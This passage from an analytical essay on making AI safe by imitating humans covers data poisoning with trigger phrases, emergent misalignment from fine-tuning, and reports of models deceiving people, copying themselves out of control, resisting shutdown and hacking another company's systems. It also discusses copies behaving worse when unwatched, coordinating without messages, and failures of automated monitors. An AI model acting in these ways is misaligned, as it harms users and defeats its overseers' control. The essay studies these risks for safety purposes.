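Vetter and colleagues studied text that was closer to malice. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the misaligned persona features, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents, each paired with a suitable prompt, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in the worst case 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment to 10.4% in one model,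 with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Training the same model on questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers.

So the villainous content matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or some feature of machine-written text, and the experiment doesn't show which. Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data had produced emergent misalignment. The obvious test would be to fine-tune a model on answers that people wrote with intent to harm.

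Training on the aspirin advice might carry its own risk if the model has already learned from textbooks that aspirin burns gums. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned. The model could then interpret the six honest receptionists as people who hurt patients on purpose. The low rates of misalignment after training on wrong human math solutions are evidence against this, but only for one kind of mistake.

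### Small amounts of bad data

A few malicious contributors may be enough to misalign a model. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed good and bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of its set. The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active at 5% bad answers, before any misbehavior appeared in the tests. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures aren't a lower limit, because earlier research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful examples, changed models' behavior with much smaller shares.

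If an attacker uses a trigger, his share of the training data hardly matters, even for a perfect imitator. Suppose he plants ten emails among 100,000, and all ten contain an odd phrase that nobody else uses. In this data, the phrase identifies the attacker, so a faithful imitator that sees it should almost always reply as he did, even though he wrote only one email in 10,000. The harm comes from imitation working properly, so more accurate training makes the trigger more reliable.

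Traits can also spread through data that a filter wouldn't flag. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Vetter and colleagues, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that language models can transmit behavioral traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits. Because the finding is about copying models rather than humans, it doesn't show that a receptionist's temper would pass into a copy of her through her lists of appointments, but it matters to developers who train new models on text from old ones.

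Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. When they retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used 120 examples of good health advice instead, 0.5% were. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

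Later work suggests that the cure is less complete than it seemed. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards can hide the misalignment from general tests, while prompts that resemble the bad examples still bring it out. They found the same for inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction requesting the bad behavior to the training examples so that the model is less likely to adopt it by default. A chain that used any of these methods would have to test its model on emails like the fraudster's.

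### A copy of Alice works for Alice

Most people are broadly honest but also look after their own interests. In Christiano's original argument, the person copied is also the user, so a copy that pursues that person's interests is exactly what the user wants. But suppose the practice runs a copy of Alice, a reliable receptionist who likes her job, wants to keep it and expects to be paid. The practice's interests differ from hers. If the practice asked whether to replace its receptionists with software, Alice would argue against it, and so would her copy.

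It is unclear whose interests a copy of Alice would pursue. Whenever Alice wrote "I need to be paid by Friday", the money was for her, so her emails are consistent with both a program that acts to benefit Alice and one that acts to benefit itself. Under Christiano's remote-control test, the program would act to benefit Alice, because we imagine her at the keyboard.

Self-preservation is a human trait that particularly worries alignment researchers. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed, even though they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. For an AI, the equivalents are being shut down and having its values changed. A copy of an ordinary person could therefore be as unlikely to cause extinction as Cohen and Hutter claim and still refuse to be switched off. How hard it would resist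 depends on whether it sees being switched off as more like dismissal or death. Alice would probably accept dismissal after some complaint, since people lose jobs and find others, but she wouldn't accept death.

Carlsmith reports that AI systems have shown some of this behavior in tests, including deceiving humans, copying themselves out of a developer's control and resisting shutdown. In the cases he reviews, the models mostly did so to pursue goals that humans can easily understand, to finish a task, or because they had shifted into another persona. He allows that some may have had a drive toward power or survival for its own sake.

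The evidence that such behavior comes from human text is suggestive. In the account of its Claude 4 models mentioned earlier, Anthropic attributed most of their harmful behavior in tests to the pretrained model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an assistant built from fragments of many speakers' personas inherits whatever values those fragments contain, and proposes shaping the assistant's persona from the start of pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could pass to the assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what the assistant is like. If human characters' traits do pass to assistants this way, a filter that removes only stories about rogue AIs would miss part of the problem.

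None of these assistants is a pure imitator, and a model trained with rewards can resist shutdown simply because it can't finish a rewarded task if it is turned off. An assistant's behavior therefore can't show how a faithful copy of Alice would act.

Alice's good record is also weaker evidence because her manager reads her emails. Suppose ten receptionists all follow the rules while supervised, but three of them would sell patients' details to an insurer if nobody were looking. Under supervision, those three write the same emails as the other seven. A faithful copy of a randomly chosen receptionist would have a three in ten chance of selling the details once it could tell that nobody was reading. Training on the supervised record can't reduce that chance, because the record contains no unsupervised emails.

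The simplest remedy is to keep checking the copy as often as the receptionists were checked. If the manager reads a random tenth of their emails, and they know this but not which tenth, the record shows how they behave under that much checking. The manager can then read a random tenth of the copy's emails too. This becomes impractical if the copy writes so many emails that no manager could read a tenth of them. The practice could instead record the receptionists when they believe nobody is watching, but it would have to deceive them, and they might find out.

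It also helps to pay demonstrators who want the work and treat them well, so that their interests and the developer's mostly agree during the recording. If messages promising a bonus for careful work always lead to a real bonus, the demonstrators learn to trust them, and a faithful copy responds to the same message with the same care, without having to be paid. This relies on the copy continuing to act like someone who expects the money, which Alice would stop doing if she learned that the money was never coming.

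Carlsmith would rather not depend on an AI's long-term interests at all. He wants systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, whether or not their motives resemble ours. A decent person partly meets this standard, since Alice wouldn't steal from the till even to pay for something she badly wanted. But she also has plans for her own future, and a faithful imitator has to copy both her plans and her scruples.

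## Choosing whose behavior is copied

Alice's copy has her plans and scruples because the dental practice chose to record her. The instruction "imitate humans" doesn't specify whether to copy Alice, Ben at the next desk, a panel of dentists, or everyone who has written about teeth online. Two developers could both follow it faithfully and build machines whose answers differ on almost everything.

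### From one person to the whole internet

If the practice copies only Alice, it can check her references and, when a reply looks odd, ask her what she would have written. But her blind spots will then affect the replies to every patient.

Michael Cohen, whose theorems on cautious imitation appeared earlier, once proposed recording households of happy, willing people. Members of a household would take turns at a computer that shows text, images or video, and they could discuss a decision before one of them types a reply. If there were many households, each would have a number, and an operator would choose which one to imitate by putting its number in front of the input. The model could then learn about people in general from all the households while answering as one of them. A commenter suggested imitating AI safety researchers and letting the copies solve the remaining safety problems.

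A developer can also pay annotators to write example answers. Annotators usually work from written instructions, so a faithful copy acts like people who are paid to follow those instructions. If the instructions forbid discussing prices, the copy won't discuss prices. The developer is therefore partly copying its own description of good behavior.

The internet provides by far the most text, but people influence a model trained on it in proportion to how much they write. People who are offline have almost no influence, and Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) point out in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* that there are billions of them, especially in the least developed countries. Developers usually train first on internet text and then on data from a smaller, chosen group, so they choose whose behavior to copy at least twice.

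### What it means to copy a group

If a driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the same data could have come from a group of drivers who each prefer one side. An imitator that samples faithfully from the group goes left on half its drives, but one that minimizes average squared error takes the average position and hits the obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* describes learning a separate policy for each way of driving instead, which becomes very slow when there are many.

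Sampling can also fail if the imitator has no memory. Suppose it picks a side at random at each of five steps, before the view from the car shows which way it is heading. The chance that all five choices agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, so the car has a 15/16 chance of changing sides at least once.

In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed this in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. Their method, which generates a series of actions at a time, used both sides but kept to one within each run. Two older methods favored one side, and another failed to commit to either. According to *IMLE Policy* (2025), any model that accurately captures several ways of acting faces this problem. Its proposed remedy is to generate several plans at each step and follow the one closest to the previous plan.

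The same difficulty arose in conversations with Cohen's households. A commenter pointed out that the imitator might use different models of the household for successive replies, and so report good weather and then bad. Cohen proposed sampling consecutive replies jointly, but conceded that the inconsistency could return after a human had stepped in.

Robots may rarely face such choices in practice. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found few real alternatives of this kind in standard simulated benchmarks, where an imitator that gives a single answer remains competitive. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested 28 benchmarks and disputes the usual explanations of why sampling methods do better. It attributes their advantage mainly to added noise and to computing each action in several steps. But those benchmarks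 measure success at physical tasks, where people mostly agree on the goal, while receptionists who disagree about which patients deserve the last appointment want different outcomes.

Suppose half the receptionists charge $50 for a missed appointment and half charge nothing. A faithful imitator charges $50 half the time, so patients who did the same thing pay different amounts by chance. An imitator that minimizes squared error charges everyone $25. Averaging caused a crash in the driving example, but here $25 may be what the receptionists would have agreed on at a meeting. The faithful imitator never charges $25, because nobody in the record does. To copy a group's compromises, a developer has to record the group making them, as Cohen's households could.

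Taking the majority answer to each question doesn't reliably produce a compromise either. Three receptionists consider a patient who wants tomorrow's only free slot:

| | Is the pain serious? | Does serious pain go ahead of the queue? | Does this patient get the slot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the patient asks these questions in three separate emails, an imitator that always gives the likeliest answer tells him that his pain is serious, that serious pain goes first, and that he can't have the slot. None of the receptionists holds that combination of views. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. A faithful imitator avoids it within one conversation, because only Alice would answer "yes" to both of the first two questions, so it continues as Alice and gives him the slot. The next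 patient with the same complaint may get Ben's answers instead.

### Whose views models express

Researchers usually find out whose views a model expresses by giving it questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. The gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it remained when the models were told to answer as a particular group. The models reflected the views of widowed people and people over 65 especially poorly.

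*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people from different countries. On tests of thinking style, models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance fell with distance from those societies (correlation −0.70). IT Brief Australia reports that Atari has since advised people who work on AI to "be allergic to the term human".

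Those models are old, but newer ones show a similar pattern within Europe. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. They compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. To score a model against one person on one question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1.

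Richer and more educated people scored higher on average, and religious people scored lower. Muslims had the lowest average of any religious group, 0.051 below Protestants. Among countries, Sweden had the highest average and Bulgaria the lowest. They were 0.09 apart, slightly less than one step on a ten-option scale. The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country the same mix of ages, incomes, education levels and other traits.

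The choice of model mattered more than any of this, since average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. But a high score doesn't always mean shared views, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that the internet explains these patterns, because people who spend the most time online scored high, but so did those who spend little or none. Wightman and colleagues think that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain some of the gaps, because most models either answer in favor of equal rights or refuse to answer.

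*The Economist* gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey in 2026. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that most favored self-expression over economic security, but that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far apart from each other, and one of them nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. Since developers pretrain on similar text, this suggests that their choices after pretraining have a large effect on the values their models express.

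A model's own answers also differ from its predictions of how other people would answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts the answers of particular groups. On survey questions it hadn't seen, its average distance from the real answers was 0.045, which on the usual definition means about 4.5% of its answers would have to change to match them. Using the national figures instead gave 0.056. Developers who want to copy Bulgarians can therefore probably get closer than a chatbot's default answers suggest, though the improvement over using national figures was modest.

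### How closely a model can copy one person

Copying a particular person is harder than matching a group, because a model can get the group's percentages right while getting most individuals wrong. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI can copy individuals, using 1,052 adults in the United States. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer their life story and opinions, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, the researchers asked them the same questions again. For the revised results below, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each person and told it to answer as that person would.

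| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in the games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The best copy matched 72.8% of a person's survey answers, which is 92% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The 92% figure makes the copy look better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer to each question already matches 59.3%. The interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. A copy given only demographics agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than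 with the person it was meant to imitate (61%).

For safety, the games matter more than the surveys, because they record what people did when they could keep money or share it. Knowing a person's life story didn't help the copies predict these choices. Their errors, from 0.27 to 0.29, were about the same as the 0.28 from guessing that everyone makes the average choice. The copies also chose the most profitable options more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values without showing how those values guide behavior when money or reputation is at stake.

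Training another model on other participants' answers raised the survey match to 75.2%, but in the games that model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. The study shows that a copy can sound like Alice in an interview and still make different decisions about money than she would. None of these copies learned from years of one person's own decisions, so the study doesn't show how good a copy trained that way could be.

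### Losing the variety of the crowd

A developer who recruits a varied group may still end up with a model that gives much the same answer every time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity on a scale where identical answers score 1 and randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

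In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs already score above 0.8. The pairs studied by Jiang and colleagues did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Of the metaphors for time that they collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river.

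A faithful imitator should mention rivers as often as its demonstrators do. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so this research doesn't show how often that is.

Park and colleagues do have a human baseline. When their model knew only people's demographics, the standard deviation of its survey answers was 70% of that of the real answers. With interviews and surveys, the figure rose to 87%. Some of the lost variation comes from asking for one answer per person. Like sampling at a low temperature, this turns a view held by 60% of the people who fit a description into the answer for all of them.

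The simulated people were also more partisan than the real participants. The average correlation between their attitudes and their ideology was 0.57 with demographics alone and 0.38 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.26 for the real participants. A practice that used such copies to represent its patients would underrepresent conservatives with some liberal views and liberals with some conservative ones.

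### Who should be copied

If nobody has a better claim than anyone else to shape a machine that everyone uses, the natural choice is to copy a random sample of its users. The developer then doesn't have to decide who is good, and groups that current models reflect poorly are represented in proportion to their share of users. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes a related check, in which regulators would compare models' answers with those of survey samples from different countries.

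However, a random sample reproduces what people do, including things they wouldn't want a machine to do. If receptionists are rude to foreign patients in 5% of their replies, a faithful copy will be rude just as often, although most of those receptionists would probably vote against installing a rude program. People have an equal right to a say in how the machine behaves, but that doesn't entitle each of them to have their own behavior copied. Common views can also conflict with other people's rights, so Zhou and colleagues tested models' answers against human rights principles as well as comparing them with the values of WEIRD countries.

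Selecting demonstrators for their character or expertise avoids copying the rude replies. Hospitals already select surgeons carefully, and the demonstrators for a machine that handles thousands of patients arguably need more careful selection than a single employee does. But someone has to decide what counts as good character, and imitation was supposed to avoid the need to specify good behavior. If the practice's hiring test favors people who never contradict a dentist, the machine won't contradict one either, and more accurate training won't correct this. Selecting for expertise in one subject isn't enough, since an AI safety researcher has no special authority on who should get the last appointment.

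A defender of selection can reply that recognizing a good receptionist is much easier than defining one, and practices do it whenever they hire. A flawed hiring test also does limited damage because even the worst choice is a real person, whereas a system that maximizes a flawed reward can find behavior that no applicant would show. This reply seems right, so selection shrinks the specification problem without removing it. The reply also depends on the copy being accurate and on the person behaving equally well in the machine's position.

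The affected public could instead choose the demonstrators. Patients could still pick experts, bargain over questions such as the missed-appointment fee, and replace a demonstrator they no longer trusted. A patient who asks why Alice's judgment should govern his treatment would get a better answer under this approach than under the others.

Electing the person to be copied doesn't protect minorities. If 60% of patients pay privately, they can elect a receptionist who puts private patients first. Voters may also know little about how the candidates behave in private, and someone has to decide beforehand who qualifies as affected and how to count the votes.

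Existing consultations don't go nearly this far. Anthropic asked 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. IP Carrier's *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026) reports that about a third of the hopes were for more time, money or mental space. Such answers could help a developer decide what to look for in a demonstrator, but the respondents didn't choose one.

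The approaches conflict less if a practice uses them for different purposes. Patients could decide what they want in a receptionist, the practice could hire people who fit that description, and a random sample of patients could review the copy's replies. If patients disagree about whether pain or waiting time should decide who gets the last appointment, they still have to settle that before anyone can say which receptionist to copy.

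## What changes when the copy is fast and numerous

Even if the patients agree on Alice and the practice's program copies her perfectly, the practice still has to decide how many copies to run and how fast. The log loss can't be used to make that choice, because it scores each reply separately. A program that matches Alice has the same average loss per reply whether it answers 50 emails a day or 50 million, and its result on Hubinger's test is also the same. But some things that are harmless when Alice does them are harmful when a program does them 50 million times a day.

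### Persuasion at machine speed

Most people try to persuade others, and hardly anyone minds. Alice might spend her lunch break arguing online with strangers about a planned parking charge outside the practice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much speed helps in this kind of argument. Participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Later, 43 of the debaters trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

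After this coaching, the debaters moved people's ratings 9.7 points further than a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI moved them 4.1 points further than the debaters did. The AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds before coaching. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

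The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

These AI systems were not copies of debaters. A faithful copy of a debater would also write short messages, because it would copy their length, but it would not need 95 seconds for each one. If it were trained on essays that each took her an hour to write, it could put an hour's worth of her work into every reply.

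Copies can also hold many conversations at once. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. At that length, a canvasser working eight hours a day would need about 40 years to talk to all 300,000 voters in a city, while ten thousand copies of her could do it in seven hours. Nobody would object to any single conversation, but one campaign could talk privately with every voter on the night before an election, leaving its opponents no time to answer.

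However, these effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that relied on copies of a person would have to time its conversations well or repeat them, though software could repeat them at little cost. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that messaging platforms control who can reach their users, and that few people outside a paid study may want to argue with a stranger for 14 minutes.

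### The arithmetic of copies

Numbers also change how harmful acts cluster. Suppose a million agents each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something harmful. On average 100 of them will do it, whether they are people or copies. The difference lies in how far the actual number strays from 100. For *N* agents that each act with probability *p*, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

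where ρ is the correlation between one agent's acting and another's. If the agents are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the number of harmful acts is nearly always between 70 and 130. If they are perfectly correlated, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10,000. Nobody acts on 9,999 occasions out of 10,000, and on the remaining one all million do.

| Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation of the number of acts | Equivalent number of independent agents |
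|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.39 | 6,250 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

The last column is the effective sample size, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in a pair of agents, but among a million it makes the standard deviation 100 times larger than it would be if the agents were independent.

Correlation between copies lowers the risk of some harms and raises the risk of others. Suppose each of a million agents has a 1-in-10,000 chance of acting harmfully. If a single act is enough for a disaster, such as releasing a dangerous virus, a million independent people are almost certain to cause it, while perfectly correlated copies have only a 1-in-10,000 chance. If the harm requires 1,000 agents to act together, the copies' chance is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least 1,000 of the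 independent people act is less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰. Copies are therefore the greater danger for harms that require many agents, as seizing power always has.

Copies of one person aren't automatically correlated, either; it depends on what the 1-in-10,000 chance describes. Suppose Alice is curt with one patient in 10,000, for no particular reason. A faithful imitator samples each reply from her probabilities, so if a million copies sample separately, their curt replies will be roughly as independent as those of a million different people.

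Suppose instead that one receptionist in 10,000 would sell patients' records if she thought nobody was watching, and that the practice can't tell whether Alice would. Then either all of her copies would sell the records or none would, because they share her character.

Or suppose Alice gives out a patient's address only when a caller tells a particular kind of sad story, and one caller in 10,000 happens to tell it. In ordinary use, her copies would make this mistake at scattered times. But a con artist who discovers the story can tell it to every copy on the same day. The average is then no longer 100, because he has made the rare situation common. Without copies, he could have used the story only on Alice.

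### How often models fail together

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, mostly by comparing different models rather than copies of one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

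Newer results follow the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Its theory predicts that the risk persists as the number of agents grows, but the paper did not test this.

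Such correlations make a panel of models much less useful than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Shared item difficulty explained little of the shortfall. By the formula in the table, adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the panel above the equivalent of 2.6 independent votes.

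*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same tasks, though the models' errors were considerably more correlated than the people's. The standard deviation of 10 for a million independent people is therefore an idealization.

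Copies of a single model can also coordinate without exchanging messages. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, and people only 3.5%. Raising the temperature made the copies' answers more varied, but people were still better at avoiding matches.

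This matters for oversight because human conspirators usually have to communicate, and somebody may intercept their messages. Copies that reason alike could settle on the same plan without communicating. But naming the same city is far easier than agreeing on a plan, so the experiment shows only a first step toward this kind of coordination.

None of these models is a pure imitator. Perfect copies of different people would fail together only as often as the people do, so a practice that copied a hundred receptionists instead of Alice alone would keep the variety among them. Imperfect copies would keep less of it, because copies trained from the same pretrained model might share that model's mistakes.

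Variety also gives people a second chance. A patient whom Alice turns away can try another practice, but that won't help if the other practice runs a copy of Alice. Kim and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring, with each firm using a language model to choose a quarter of the applicants to interview. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had chosen by lottery, the figure would have been 0.3%.

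But a lottery is an odd standard, since 20 careful, independent employers would also reject many of the same weak applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people are shut out of everything. They also warn against relying on the comparison with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest.

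### Orders that nobody refuses

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs help from soldiers, clerks, engineers and police officers, and any of them might refuse or report the plot. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the plotter instead uses 1,000 copies of one such person, and all the copies make the same decision, the chance that none of them reports it is 99%.

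Copies also make recruitment easier. If one person in 1,000 would carry out any order, a plotter who needs 1,000 such people has to search through about a million, and many of those he approaches might report him. If he can make copies, he only needs to find one such person and run 1,000 copies of them.

An operator can also repeat a request that the copy has refused. Alice would remember the first request, but the operator can delete the conversation, restart her copy from an earlier point and word the request differently. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give him a 63% chance of persuading the copy at least once, and 500 give him more than 99%. The copy may be perfectly faithful throughout, since Alice might also have agreed if he had found the right words on his first attempt.

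Real plots don't always depend on complete secrecy. A ruler may hardly notice ten objectors out of 1,000 if he can replace them, but he falls when refusal spreads from one person to the next. Copies could be a stronger check than people. If every clerk were a copy of someone who would never falsify an election result, the ruler couldn't find a clerk who would. This check would depend on who chooses the person to copy and who can retrain or replace the copies afterwards.

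Running many fast copies weakens Cohen and Hutter's appeal to the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Everyone who tried worked at human speed, had one body and needed other people to cooperate. Their failures are evidence about what people can achieve under those conditions, and having many obedient copies removes some of those conditions.

Grilo replies to Barnett that many imitators would exist at once, so no single one would get far ahead. That reply also depends on the imitators being rivals. Copies of Alice that all work for Alice, or all obey the same employer, wouldn't hold each other back.

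Cohen and Hutter's conclusion may still hold, because they ask whether an imitator would itself take control and then let humanity die out. A copy of a loyal clerk would not try to rule anyone, but the person giving it orders might use a million copies to do so. A guarantee about the copy's own behavior does not cover what that person does.

### A comparison with nobody

The formal guarantee has a similar gap. Cohen and colleagues compare the imitator with a demonstrator who takes the same number of steps in the same environment, where a step is an action followed by an observation. If a copy of Alice sends 11,000 emails in a minute, the comparison is with Alice sending 11,000 emails, which would take her about a year. During that year she would also have read replies, slept, talked to colleagues and heard complaints from her manager. After nearly every email, the copy observes only that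 nobody has replied yet.

The comparison therefore depends on the probability that Alice would do something terrible if she could send thousands of emails before getting a reply. That probability exists mathematically, but nobody can estimate it because no one has ever worked that way.

The guarantee also weakens as steps accumulate. The bound on the divergence between the two courses of events grows with the number of steps to the power 2/3, so 1,000 times as many steps make it about 100 times as large. In a run 1,000 times as long, the bound on rare events, already useless for the travel agent, would apply only to events with a probability below about *e*<sup>−6×10²¹</sup>.

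Asking for help becomes harder too. The imitator of the travel agent asked her roughly 487 questions in 32,768 steps. At 100 steps a second, it would finish those steps in five and a half minutes and ask her roughly three questions every two seconds. It would have to wait for her or guess, and the theorems no longer apply if it guesses. When Cohen discussed his households of demonstrators, he accepted that people couldn't read everything a fast copy had read. He suggested having them review only the last hundred or so exchanges before choosing an action.

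Many copies of an imitator can learn separately or share one learner, and the choice affects how they fail. The chance that the travel agent's imitator ever drops the true model of her is at most 5.3 in a billion. If a million copies learned separately, the chance that at least one dropped it could be as high as 0.5%. If they shared one learner, the chance would still be at most 5.3 in a billion, but if that learner dropped the true model, every copy would lose it at once.

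### Limits on speed, number and access

The obvious answer to all of these problems is to avoid running a copy quickly or in large numbers. The practice can run one copy of Alice at her normal speed and give it the same keys and passwords she has. Her past behavior is then a much better guide to what the copy will do. The persuasion experiment supports this, since the AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to a human pace.

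Software also allows controls that would be impossible with people. An operator can stop every copy at once. Correlation also helps with testing, because all copies of Alice share the same character flaws, so a test that exposes a flaw in one copy reveals it in all of them. Checking a million different employees for the same flaw would take a million tests. The test must still include the situation that brings the flaw out.

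A single Alice at normal speed does only one receptionist's work. Developers build AI systems largely to get more than that, and current deployments already far exceed human numbers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. Of the more than a billion decisions the company analyzed that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000.

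People saw almost none of this directly. Each week, a second monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a human, at most one for every four million decisions.

Operators at this scale therefore depend on software to monitor other software, and shared errors matter again. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. For the same reason, the practice shouldn't use one copy of Alice to check another. A copy of Ben would be better, and occasional checks by Ben himself would be better still.

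Limits on access can also fail. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI reported in early September 2026 that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models.

Developers trained these models, like Anthropic's agents, by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the hack is not evidence that copies of people would do the same. But it shows that an operator may discover a breach only after it happens, and a fast copy could do a lot of damage before then.

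Limits set by the operator also work only if the operator wants them. A dental practice has little reason to run a million copies of Alice. But a campaign that wants to reach every voter tonight, or an official who wants 1,000 clerks who won't talk, has a strong reason to run many copies. Those operators would have to accept limits that somebody else imposes.

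## A human policy in situations no human has faced

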